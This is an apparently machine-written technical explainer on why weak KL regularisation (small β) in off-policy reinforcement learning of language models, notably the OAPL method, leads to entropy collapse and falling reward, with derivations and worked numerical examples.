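# Entropy collapse and falling reward in off-policy reinforcement learning of language models when regularisation is weak

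## Off-policy training and the role of the coefficient β

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from another model, usually a copy from some updates earlier. Off-policy training makes better use of hardware, but it needs a limit on how far the model may move from the copy that wrote its data. In one family of methods, a coefficient β sets that limit. A small β means weak regularisation, which lets the model move further from the older copy.

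Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, trained a model with one of these methods, OAPL, at several values of β. At small values, the model's output rapidly lost diversity (entropy collapse) and its accuracy on held-out problems fell (reward degradation). Yet Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), who introduced OAPL in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, had used an equally small β and reported stable training. The two teams used slightly different losses.

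### Prompts, responses and checked answers

A prompt x is the text the model receives, for instance a competition mathematics problem. A response y is everything the model writes back, reasoning included. The model produces it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, so the probability of a whole response is a product over its T tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

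The reward r(x, y) comes from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs submitted code against tests. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mainly considers the simplest case, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Many chat models learn instead from a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences. Optimising hard enough against this network can keep raising the predicted score while the text gets worse. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert says verifiable rewards are much less prone to this. The reward degradation in the experiments on β is a different failure, in which the model solves fewer held-out problems or stops improving early, and its score reflects this.

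Most of these methods sample a group of G responses to each prompt and compare them with one another. Ritter and colleagues used groups of eight, and Sakhi and colleagues used groups of four. A response's advantage is its reward minus a baseline for the prompt, so it is positive when the response scores above the baseline. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, there is nothing to compare. *KARL* (2026), which applied OAPL to agents that search document collections, dropped such prompts before training.

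### Why training systems learn from stale responses

Generating responses is the slow part of training. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DORA* that it takes 50 to 80 percent of the time in each step. On their workloads, the 99th-percentile response was more than ten times as long as the median. A synchronous system finishes every response before it updates the model, so most of its processors sit idle while a few long responses finish. Discarding the long responses is a poor remedy because they tend to contain the extended reasoning that training is meant to encourage.

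In an asynchronous system, the samplers keep generating with the last weights they received while the trainer updates on the samples that have finished. Hu and colleagues measured up to 2.12 times the throughput of synchronous training on public benchmarks, with no loss of convergence.

The drawback of off-policy training is that the responses come from an older copy of the model, called the behaviour policy, π_old. The policy lag is the number of training steps between this copy and the current model. The weights may be updated several times while a long response is being generated, so its tokens can have different lags. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) average the lag over the tokens. They also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, under different caps on the lag. Looser caps slowed early learning, most visibly at a cap of 8. Ritter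 and colleagues used lags of up to about 400 steps.

Lag counts the updates between the behaviour policy and the learner. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) uses a separate term, policy drift, for how far the learner's token distributions have moved from the behaviour policy's. A hundred small updates may produce less drift than five large ones. Some mismatch remains even at lag zero, because the generation and training software can assign different probabilities to the same tokens under identical weights. The common correction is to weight each sample by the ratio of new to old probabilities and clip extreme ratios, but OAPL does not use such weights.

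### KL divergence and entropy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For the trained policy and the behaviour policy it is

KL(π ‖ π_old) = E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) ]

where E_{y∼π} denotes an average over responses from π. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, and its logarithm is the log-ratio. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: this version penalises π for putting probability where π_old puts little.

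Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. At one position in a response, with p(a) the probability of token a coming next, the per-token entropy is

H_t = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a)

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when the model is certain of the next token and log 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit for entropy in natural logarithms), when the probability is split evenly between two tokens. The entropy of the whole response, −E_{y∼π}[log π(y | x)], equals the expected sum of these per-token values. As *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) notes, the KL divergence of the whole response is also the expected sum of its per-token values, provided both calculations use the same distribution over finished responses.

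A 4,000-token response that averages 0.3 nats per token has a whole-response entropy of 1,200 nats. Training curves normally show the per-token average, whereas the penalty that β multiplies acts on whole responses. Names for the average can mislead. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) calls it "policy entropy", while *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives "sequence-level mean entropy" as a common name for the same kind of quantity. With stale data, it can also be unclear which policy's entropy is reported. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) computes entropy from the policy in training, even on text that an older policy wrote. Entropy collapse means that the entropy of the policy in training falls to near zero, so the model keeps producing nearly the same text.

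### From a penalty to a regression

The starting point is a trade-off. For each prompt, find the policy π that maximises

E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_old)

A short rearrangement solves it. Write out the KL term and gather everything under one average:

−β E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y | x) / ( π_old(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Its sum over all responses is Z(x) = E_{y∼π_old}[exp(r(x, y)/β)], and dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

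π*(y | x) = π_old(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective is

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

which is the form that Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives. The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only at π = π*. So π* is the unique maximiser. It is the exponential target: the old policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled. A response that π_old could never produce stays impossible.

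The value of the objective at this optimum is V*(x) = β log Z(x). Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives

β log( π*(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − V*(x)

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage. The approach works off-policy because this equation holds for every response, whichever policy generated it. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, call this property generation consistency. In a small tabular problem with data from the reference policy, they found that a loss enforcing the consistency condition converged to π*, but an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty did not.

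V* is still unknown, since Z averages over every possible response. Brantley and colleagues estimate it from a sampled group:

V̂(x) = β log( (1/G) Σ_i exp(r_i/β) )

This is the log-sum-exp baseline, which approaches the highest reward in the group as β goes to zero and the mean reward as β grows. For example, if two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, and the baseline is 0.36 at β = 1 and 0.9986 at β = 0.001. The estimate is biased for a finite group because the logarithm is nonlinear, but the bias shrinks as G grows.

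The loss then asks the log-ratio to match the estimated advantage:

Σ_x Σ_i ( β log( π(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) ) − ( r_i − V̂(x) ) )²

If V̂ were exactly V*, the exponential target would make every term zero. Zhang states that for the target to be the only such policy, the data must cover every feasible response and the network must be able to represent the target. No real run meets the first condition.

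Sakhi and colleagues expand the square, which makes the job of β easier to see. Writing Â_i for r_i − V̂(x), minimising the loss amounts to maximising, on each sampled response,

Â_i log π(y_i | x) − (β/2) ( log( π(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) ) )²

The first term raises the probability of responses with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. The second term penalises changes in either direction, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

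### A*-PO and the OAPL loop

Brantley and colleagues devised the loss for a method they call A*-PO. There the model in the denominator is a fixed reference, the baseline comes from one batch of its responses before training begins, and the updates use fresh responses from the current policy, one per prompt. OAPL, short for Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy, keeps the loss and changes the data. The stale sampler both writes the responses and serves as the anchor:

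1. Copy the trainer's weights to the sampler, so that π_old and π start out the same.
2. Sample G responses to each prompt from π_old and store them with their log-probabilities.
3. Update π by gradient descent on the regression loss; sampling can continue in the meantime.
4. After L updates, copy the weights across again, empty the store and go back to step 2.

The lag therefore rises from zero towards L and returns to zero at each synchronisation. Emptying the store ensures that each baseline uses responses from a single policy. Ritter and colleagues set L to 50 in their main mathematics runs, also tried 100, and used 418 for code. *KARL* went further, generating one large dataset per round and running at most three rounds.

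### Two temperatures with interchangeable names

The coefficient β appears twice in the loss, first in front of the log-ratio and then inside the log-sum-exp baseline. The derivation uses the same value in both places, but in practice a team can set them separately. From here on, β means only the first, the regularisation strength, and β_V means the second, the value temperature. A setting is coupled when β_V = β and decoupled when β_V is much larger than β.

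Brantley and colleagues (A*-PO) and Ritter and colleagues (OAPL) both decoupled β from β_V. Both used β = 0.001, with β_V = 0.5 for A*-PO and β_V = 1 for OAPL. Brantley and colleagues chose a large β_V to make the value estimate smoother and a small β to leave more room to pursue reward. When Sakhi and colleagues tested OAPL at different values of β, they used the same β in the baseline, so their runs were coupled.

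The choice changes the training signal a good deal. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, β_V = 1 gives correct answers an advantage of +0.64 and wrong ones −0.36. Coupling at 0.001 gives +0.0014 and −0.9986, so nearly all of the signal lowers the probability of wrong answers.

The subscripts on β differ between papers. Brantley and colleagues, Ritter and colleagues and *KARL* use β₁ for the value temperature and β₂ for the regularisation strength, while Sakhi and colleagues use the reverse. The appendix of Ritter and colleagues also lists an unrelated β₁ and β₂, which are parameters of the AdamW optimiser.

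### A different penalty with the same symbol

Much of the literature uses β for the weight of a KL penalty to a fixed model, usually the one from which reinforcement learning started. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) allows the reference to be either the old policy or the initial fine-tuned model. The formula is the same either way, but only the penalty to the initial model limits how far the policy can move over the whole run, because the old policy is updated during training.

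*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that if each round reaches its exponential target exactly and the next round uses the result as its anchor, T rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/T. This is because each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β). OAPL's β therefore restrains how far the policy moves in each round, but doesn't cap its total distance from the original model.

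Recent training recipes often omit the penalty for diverging from the original model. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5, a large language model, removed it to speed up learning, and the recent Kimi models were also trained without it. His group found that a small penalty made collapse less severe in agents that work in a computer terminal but also lowered reward, and set the penalty to zero. Ritter and colleagues omit it as well. A report of training "without KL" may therefore describe a run that is still regularised toward the sampler, though not toward the original model.

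### Why anyone wants a small β

Raising β strengthens the regularisation but also slows learning, and with long responses it does so at values that look harmless. The loss weighs β times the log-ratio of a whole response against a reward of at most 1. Suppose training has shifted the model's style a little, changing the log-probability of each token by 0.01 nats in the same direction. Over 4,000 tokens, this adds up to a log-ratio of 40 nats. With β = 0.1, the weighted log-ratio is 4, several times the largest possible reward, and much of the update goes into undoing the shift, whereas with β = 0.001 it is only 0.04 and the reward dominates.

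Long lags tighten the constraint because they leave fewer synchronisations, each of which resets the log-ratio to roughly zero and lets the policy move further. Over 1,000 updates, a run with L = 32 gets 31 resets and a run with L = 256 gets three. This is probably why Sakhi and colleagues remark that small β is necessary to allow learning when the lag is large. In an ablation by Zhang and Zhang, which used a different loss, fixing the reference lowered their method's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.58 with periodic refreshes to 32.96.

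Very strong penalties keep training stable. *ARMOR* (2026) set the coefficient of a KL penalty to 1.0 as a stress test, with the best earlier policy as anchor, and found that training stayed stable only because the policy was held too close to the anchor to explore and improve. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) reports a usable middle range for β on countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Too large a β stalled learning, and too small a β led to collapse. The best value was 0.001, which Ritter and colleagues also chose for OAPL and which was the smallest that Sakhi and colleagues tested.

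## Theory: why the exponential target becomes sharp as β shrinks

The exponential target multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(r/β) and divides by the normaliser Z(x). A training run has to estimate Z(x) from a small group, which adds error of its own, but much of what a small β does is already visible with the exact value. Take two responses to the same prompt. They share the same Z(x), so it cancels from their ratio:

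π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [ π_old(y₁ | x) / π_old(y₂ | x) ] × exp(d/β)

Here d is the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂. This gap multiplies the probability of y₁ relative to y₂ by exp(d/β), the sensitivity factor. For a gap of 0.01, the factor is about 1.1 at β = 0.1, 2.7 at β = 0.01 and 22,000 at β = 0.001. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 gives a factor on the order of 10⁴³.

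### Graded rewards

A graded reward can take many values, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes or the score from a reward model. As β goes to zero, the target's probability concentrates on the responses with the highest reward, or on a single response if only one has that reward.

At larger β, a response can make up for a lower reward with a higher old probability. GX-Chen and colleagues simulate two good responses with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The reference policy makes the first about seven times as likely as the second (log-probabilities of roughly −4.05 and −5.95). The two are equally likely in the target when the reward gap equals β times the gap in log-probability, which happens at β ≈ 0.13. In the simulation, the more likely response changed between β = 0.15 and 0.10.

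The sensitivity factor is the same whether a reward gap is real or comes from noise in the grader. Suppose a grader scores two equally good proofs at 0.81 and 0.80. At β = 0.1, the target keeps both in nearly their old proportions. At β = 0.001, it multiplies the ratio of the first proof's probability to the second's by about 22,000, even though grading them again might reverse the scores.

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) studies a related problem where the learner estimates each action's value from samples. If the estimate has error f, the learned policy is proportional to the exact target times exp(f/β). The loss in the regularised objective grows with the square of the error when the error is smaller than β, and in proportion to the error when it is larger. The same policy formula applies to errors in a reward, so if β is cut tenfold, rewards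 must be ten times as precise to keep the policy equally close to its target.

Small reward errors mainly reduce diversity. Choosing the proof that scored 0.01 too high loses very little true reward, but the other proof disappears from the target. Large errors on rare responses are more dangerous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors (ones that are occasionally enormous) in a learned reward. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 rules out the most extreme cases.

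### Right-or-wrong rewards

With rewards of 1 and 0, the target has a simple form. Let p be the probability that π_old answers the prompt correctly. Then Z(x) = (1 − p) + p exp(1/β), and the density ratios are

correct answers: 1 / ( p + (1 − p) exp(−1/β) )

wrong answers: exp(−1/β) / ( p + (1 − p) exp(−1/β) )

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, derive the behaviour of both at small β. The ratio for correct answers approaches 1/p and stops there, while the ratio for wrong answers keeps shrinking like (1/p) exp(−1/β). For a success rate of 1/4 the numbers are:

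| β | Share of correct answers in the target | Density ratio, correct | Log-ratio, wrong (nats) | The same per token, over 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 1.90 | −0.36 | −0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 4.00 | −8.6 | −0.002 |
| 0.01 | above 99.99% | 4.00 | −98.6 | −0.024 |
| 0.001 | above 99.99% | 4.00 | −998.6 | −0.24 |

At β = 0.1, fewer than one in 7,000 answers sampled from the target are wrong, so its samples are practically indistinguishable from those at β = 0.001. Reducing β further only makes wrong answers less probable, but the log-probability gap between correct and wrong answers that the policy must match grows as 1/β, without limit.

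A drop of 0.24 nats per token multiplies the probability of every token in a 4,096-token response by about 0.78. If the model averages 0.3 nats of entropy per token, a typical sampled token has a log-probability of about −0.3, and the target lowers this to −0.54 throughout every wrong response. Correct and wrong responses to one prompt usually share much of their wording, so this change will probably make some correct responses less likely too.

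In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) suggests choosing β to give the target a desired success rate. For a target that is 90 percent correct, β should be about 0.23 if the original model succeeds 10 percent of the time and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A β of 0.001 is far below both values.

Dymetman also proves that as β goes to zero, the target converges to what he calls the filtered model, which is π_old restricted to its correct answers and rescaled to sum to one. If one correct solution was 15 times as likely as another under π_old, it is 15 times as likely under the target at every β. With p = 1/4, no response becomes more than four times as likely as before, so a long response that had a probability of exp(−1200) reaches at most exp(−1198.6). The KL divergence of the target from π_old stays below log 4, or 1.39 nats, for the whole response. Repeating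 the update doesn't change the limit, since T exact rounds at β equal one round at β/T.

With right-or-wrong rewards, a sharp target does not imply collapse onto one answer. This is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that equal rewards and weak regularisation tend to produce targets with a single dominant solution. When rewards are equal, the target inherits its imbalance from the reference policy, and lowering β does not change this imbalance.

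This protection depends on the rewards being exactly equal. If a team adds a small brevity bonus to a right-or-wrong reward, cancelling a 15-fold difference in old probability takes a bonus of β log 15, which is 0.27 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0027 at β = 0.001. At the smaller β, a bonus that looks negligible next to the reward for correctness determines which correct answers remain likely.

A wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets the same boost as a correct one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with an unreliable verifier and finds that any positive β keeps the share of bad responses below 100 percent, though the share can get arbitrarily close to 100 percent as β approaches zero.

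### When the model cannot represent the target

Dymetman nevertheless argues that small β leads to collapse in practice, because a real model may be unable to represent the filtered distribution. His argument rests on a comparison of two policies. Write J for the KL-regularised objective and s for a policy's success rate. Then

J(π′) − J(π) = [ s(π′) − s(π) ] − β [ KL(π′ ‖ π_old) − KL(π ‖ π_old) ]

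As β shrinks, even a slight advantage in success rate outweighs a large difference in KL divergence. This is harmless if the model can represent the filtered distribution, which has the smallest divergence of any policy with a success rate of 1. If the model cannot represent it, the best policy it can represent is the one that is correct most often. Dymetman expects this policy to repeat one or a few correct answers.

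Memorising an answer is easy, since the model only has to put nearly all its probability on the next token of one text. Matching the filtered distribution is harder. By Bayes' rule, its probability for the next token a is

π_old(a | prefix) × S(prefix, a) / S(prefix)

where S is the chance that π_old will finish correctly from that point. The network would have to know, at every position, how each possible token changes its own chance of success.

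Dymetman illustrates the argument with an example small enough to calculate exactly. The vocabulary has three tokens and every response has three positions, so there are 27 possible sequences. The verifier accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match, and the original model produces one of these about 35 percent of the time. In the trained model, the last token can depend only on the middle one, so it cannot learn the rule. Gradient ascent on J gave these results:

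| β | Entropy of the trained policy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 has 37%, the rest is widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000, 111 and 222 together have 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 has 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 has 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 has 99.6% |

The filtered distribution has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. After training at small β, the restricted model's total variation distance from it (half the summed absolute differences in probability) was about 0.67, whereas the best policy Dymetman found in the same class had a distance of 0.37. The pattern held for eight randomly generated original models.

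The example shows that the mechanism can work, but several of its features do not carry over to language models. Its last token cannot depend on the first, whereas a transformer reads the whole prefix. GX-Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the common belief that minimising KL(π ‖ π*) drops modes. In their simulations, a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with several peaks missed some of the peaks, but a flexible distribution fitted them all. However, Dymetman cites proofs that some simple verifiers define filtered distributions that no standard autoregressive model can match. These proofs do not establish how large the mismatch is on mathematics problems.

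Response length also affects the penalty for collapse. A policy that always gives the same response y has a KL divergence of −log π_old(y | x) from the old policy. In the example, this is around 3 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3, which is less than the gain in success from collapsing. For a typical 4,000-token response at 0.3 nats per token, the divergence is 1,200 nats, so even at β = 0.001 the penalty is 1.2, more than the reward for a correct answer.

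On this rough calculation, a β of 0.001 should still discourage collapse onto one typical long response. But the penalty for collapsing onto a short, predictable response of 300 tokens at 0.1 nats each would be only 0.03. Refreshing the behaviour policy also reduces the penalty. If ten rounds at a β of 0.001 act roughly like one at 0.0001, the penalty for the long response falls to 0.12.

Collapse can occur even when the model is able to represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman gave the trained model the full context, which made this possible, but gradient ascent from the original model still collapsed at small β. The steep early gain in success rate pushed the policy towards a single answer before it could approach the filtered distribution. Starting from a solution at moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests that the optimisation path caused it.

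Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one way this can happen. They analyse a policy that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the gradient of expected reward. The log of the probability ratio between outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a its advantage over the mean reward. Take two correct answers with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05 when every other answer is wrong. Both have an advantage of 0.8, so the difference is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, and the commoner answer pulls ahead although the rewards are equal. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable under this objective. For equal rewards that seems too strong as a practical prediction, because the advantages shrink as wrong answers disappear and the drift slows with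 them. A KL penalty opposes the drift, so a smaller β leaves less to hold it back.

Both accounts assume that training maximises J or the expected reward, whereas OAPL minimises a squared error in log-ratios. Maximising J and minimising the squared error both lead to π* when data is unlimited and the model can represent π*, but they can lead to very different policies when the model cannot represent it.

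Consider a model that cannot tell correct from wrong answers at all. It cannot raise its success rate, so the best it can do for J is to stay at π_old. The squared loss rewards a different move. Suppose the model can only shift the log-ratio of every sampled response by the same amount. The best shift is the average of the values that the target requires, which at β = 0.001 and p = 1/4 is

0.25 × 1.4 − 0.75 × 998.6 ≈ −749 nats

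The loss therefore falls when all the sampled responses, including the correct ones, become far less likely. Their probability must move to texts that π_old rarely or never produced, and the loss does not ensure that those texts are correct. This is an extreme case, because a real model can distinguish some correct answers from wrong ones. But it shows that a model with limited capacity could fail under OAPL's loss without settling on a memorised correct answer.

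Experiments with language models offer only indirect support for the misspecification argument. *ARMOR* tracked the KL divergence in both directions while training with a KL penalty. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π_ref is the reference model, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) fell much more slowly. *ARMOR* interprets the remaining gap as a sign that the policy had dropped useful ways of reasoning. That may be right, but the exact target has the same asymmetry even though it keeps every correct answer. For p = 1/4 and β = 0.1, KL(π* ‖ π_old) is 1.4 nats and KL(π_old ‖ π*) is 6.1, because the second counts the suppressed wrong answers. Showing that useful reasoning had disappeared would require measuring diversity among the correct responses.

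### Exponentially weighted likelihood

An older way to fit the exponential target is to train on the sampled responses as in ordinary supervised learning, but with exponential weights. The model maximises

Σ_i exp(A_i/β) log π(y_i | x)

where A_i is the advantage of response i. With unlimited data from π_old, the best policy is again the exponential target.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to simulated robots and simple games. In each iteration, the agent added about 2,000 new samples to a store of the latest 50,000, fitted a value function to the returns, and then fitted the policy with the weighted likelihood. Peng and colleagues set β to 0.05 and capped the weights at 20, because some weights became so large that the gradients exploded. An action reaches this cap when its advantage is 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15. All actions with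 larger advantages get the same weight, which makes training more stable, but the policy no longer aims at the exact exponential target.

*Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) still clips exponential weights. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) instead uses weights that grow linearly with positive advantage, because exponential weights can concentrate the fit on a few samples when β is small.

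The effective sample size measures this concentration. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) defines it as the reciprocal of the sum of the squared weights, after the weights are scaled to sum to 1. It is N for N equal weights and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. For eight responses with scores of 0.50, 0.51, ..., 0.57, the effective sample size is 7.6 at β = 0.1, 2.2 at β = 0.01 and 1.0 at β = 0.001. At β = 0.001, the model is in effect learning to copy one response, which may have scored highest only because of noise.

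With right-or-wrong rewards, the effective sample size cannot fall below the number of correct responses in the sample. If two of the eight responses are correct, it is already 2 at β = 0.1 and falls no further. But two responses poorly represent all the correct answers that π_old could have given. Repeated training on them can push the model towards reproducing just those two, although the exact target would also give probability to the others. Sakhi and colleagues identify this rapid concentration on a few observed responses as a cause of entropy collapse under weighted likelihood.

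OAPL uses plain advantages instead of exponential weights. Together with its squared penalty, this makes the push on each response proportional to

A_i − β log( π(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) )

This cannot explode as exp(A_i/β) can, so the failure that led Peng and colleagues to cap their weights does not directly apply here. Instead, a small β makes the push last longer. With the exact baseline and p = 1/4, the push against a wrong answer at β = 0.1 reaches zero once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 8.6 nats. At β = 0.001, the push still has 90 percent of its original strength after a fall of 100 nats.

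## Theory: what changes when the baseline is estimated from a few samples

OAPL's log-sum-exp baseline estimates the optimal value V*(x) from a few responses. Sakhi and colleagues argue that in the coupled setting, noise in this estimate changes the loss's target policy. In their analysis, the new target is more aggressive than the exponential one and more prone to entropy collapse.

### A group of four with one correct answer

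Suppose the model answers a prompt four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the coupled baseline is β log((exp(1/β) + 3)/4).

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.861 | 0.9986 |
| Advantage of the correct answer | +0.139 | +0.0014 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | −0.861 | −0.9986 |
| Log-ratio with zero loss, correct answer (nats) | +1.39 | +1.39 |
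| Log-ratio with zero loss, each wrong answer (nats) | −8.6 | −998.6 |

The last two rows are the advantages divided by β. They match the log-ratios of the exact target at a success rate of 1/4, because a quarter of the samples in this group are correct.

Right after a synchronisation the log-ratios are zero, so the push on each response equals its advantage. In the earlier group with two correct answers out of eight, the wrong answers receive nearly all of the push at β = 0.001 and still about 95 percent at β = 0.1.

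The cause is a baseline so close to the highest reward in the group that the correct answer can barely score above it. Brantley and colleagues got better results as they lowered the value temperature to 1/8. They warn of a related risk at smaller values, where the baseline may be overly optimistic and impossible for the model to reach.

### The stationarity equation

Expanding the square in OAPL's loss gave an advantage-weighted log-likelihood minus a penalty on the squared log-ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) similarly interprets a related loss from the developers of the Kimi models as REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method) plus a squared penalty.

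A response's advantage depends on the other members of its group. With unlimited data, only its average over all possible groups affects the best policy. Call this average A(y), and write ρ(y) for the density ratio π(y)/π_old(y). For one prompt, the problem is to maximise

Σ_y π_old(y) [ A(y) log ρ(y) − (β/2) (log ρ(y))² ]

subject to the new probabilities summing to one. Sakhi and colleagues add a Lagrange multiplier βτ for this constraint and set the derivative for each response to zero:

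A(y)/ρ(y) − β log ρ(y)/ρ(y) − βτ = 0

Multiplying by ρ(y)/β and rearranging gives the stationarity equation:

log ρ(y) + τ ρ(y) = A(y)/β

If τ were zero, each density ratio would be exp(A/β). The τ term makes the probabilities sum to one. Averaging the equation over π_old shows that βτ equals the average of A − β log ρ, the push that remains on the sampled responses at the solution. When τ is negative, making those responses less likely overall would still reduce the loss, but normalisation prevents this.

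To solve for ρ, take exponentials of both sides and multiply by τ:

τρ exp(τρ) = τ exp(A/β)

The Lambert W function is the inverse of w exp(w), so W(z) is the number w for which w exp(w) = z. Therefore

ρ(y) = W( τ exp(A(y)/β) ) / τ

W(z) is close to z for small positive z and grows only about as fast as log z for large z. There are two solutions when z is between −1/e and 0, and none when z is below −1/e. Sakhi and colleagues use the solution closer to zero, called the principal branch.

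### Three regimes

The sign of τ depends on the total probability that the simple solution exp(A/β) would assign:

M = Σ_y π_old(y) exp(A(y)/β)

If M is above one, τ must be positive to bring the total down. If M is one, τ is zero, and if M is below one, τ is negative. The table shows the resulting density ratios for three fixed values of τ.

| A/β | τ = 1 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
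| 0 | 0.57 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 7.93 | 22,026 | no solution |

When τ is positive, responses with large advantages get much less weight than under the exponential rule, while poor responses get about the same. Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism because it keeps the policy from concentrating on a few responses that happened to score well. At τ = 0 the solution is the exponential target. They regard this case as fragile because a small error in the baseline makes τ positive or negative.

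A negative τ raises the density ratio ρ above exp(A/β) and makes it more sensitive to errors in the advantage A. This is because the derivative of ρ with respect to A/β is ρ/(1 + τρ), and the denominator approaches zero as τρ approaches −1. Sakhi and colleagues call this regime unstable.

### Why a finite group makes τ negative

Sakhi and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that the coupled baseline makes τ negative. Within any sampled group, exp(Â_i/β) equals exp(r_i/β) divided by the group's mean of exp(r_j/β). These values average exactly one within each group, so the expected value of exp(Â_i/β) over all groups is also one.

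The population problem, however, contains exp(A/β), where A(y) is the average of Â_i over the groups that contain y. The exponential is convex, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. Therefore M ≤ 1 and τ ≤ 0. Both inequalities are strict if the advantage of the same response varies from group to group, as it normally does when groups are finite.

The decoupled setting avoids this result. When β_V is large, the baseline is close to the group's mean reward, and the same inequality then implies that M is greater than one.

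### Checking the theory at two values of β

Sakhi and colleagues observed the collapse at small β, so a negative τ explains it only if something about the negative regime gets worse as β falls. They give no numerical example, but we can use their formulas to work one out for a prompt that π_old answers correctly a quarter of the time, with groups of four samples.

A correct response shares its group with three others. The chance that none of those three is correct is 42 percent, and the chances that one, two or three are correct are 42, 14 and 2 percent. The loss is zero when the log-ratio is log 4, log 2, log(4/3) or 0, respectively, at either value of β apart from tiny corrections. The average of these log-ratios, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.918, which corresponds to a density ratio of 2.50.

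Correct answers therefore contribute 0.25 × 2.50 ≈ 0.63 to the new probability. Wrong answers add about 0.005 at β = 0.1 and almost nothing at β = 0.001. M is about 0.63 at both values, and solving for the multiplier gives τ ≈ −0.117 at both. For this prompt, neither the sign nor the size of τ can explain why the smaller β is worse.

The solution is not especially sharp. At τ ≈ −0.117, the density ratio of correct answers rises from 2.50 to about 4.0, which only makes up for the missing probability and matches their ratio under the exponential target.

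The result does depend on the success rate:

| Success rate of π_old | Group size | M at β = 0.1 | M at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 25% | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 4 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 8 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

On hard prompts, the missing probability grows as β falls. A wrong answer is usually in a group with no correct answer, where its advantage is zero. The few groups that do contain a correct answer lower its average advantage. The reduction is only moderate at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.001 it is enough to drive the wrong answer's density ratio to practically zero. For a training set full of hard prompts, the theory could therefore predict some of the dependence on β that it does not predict at a success rate of 25 percent.

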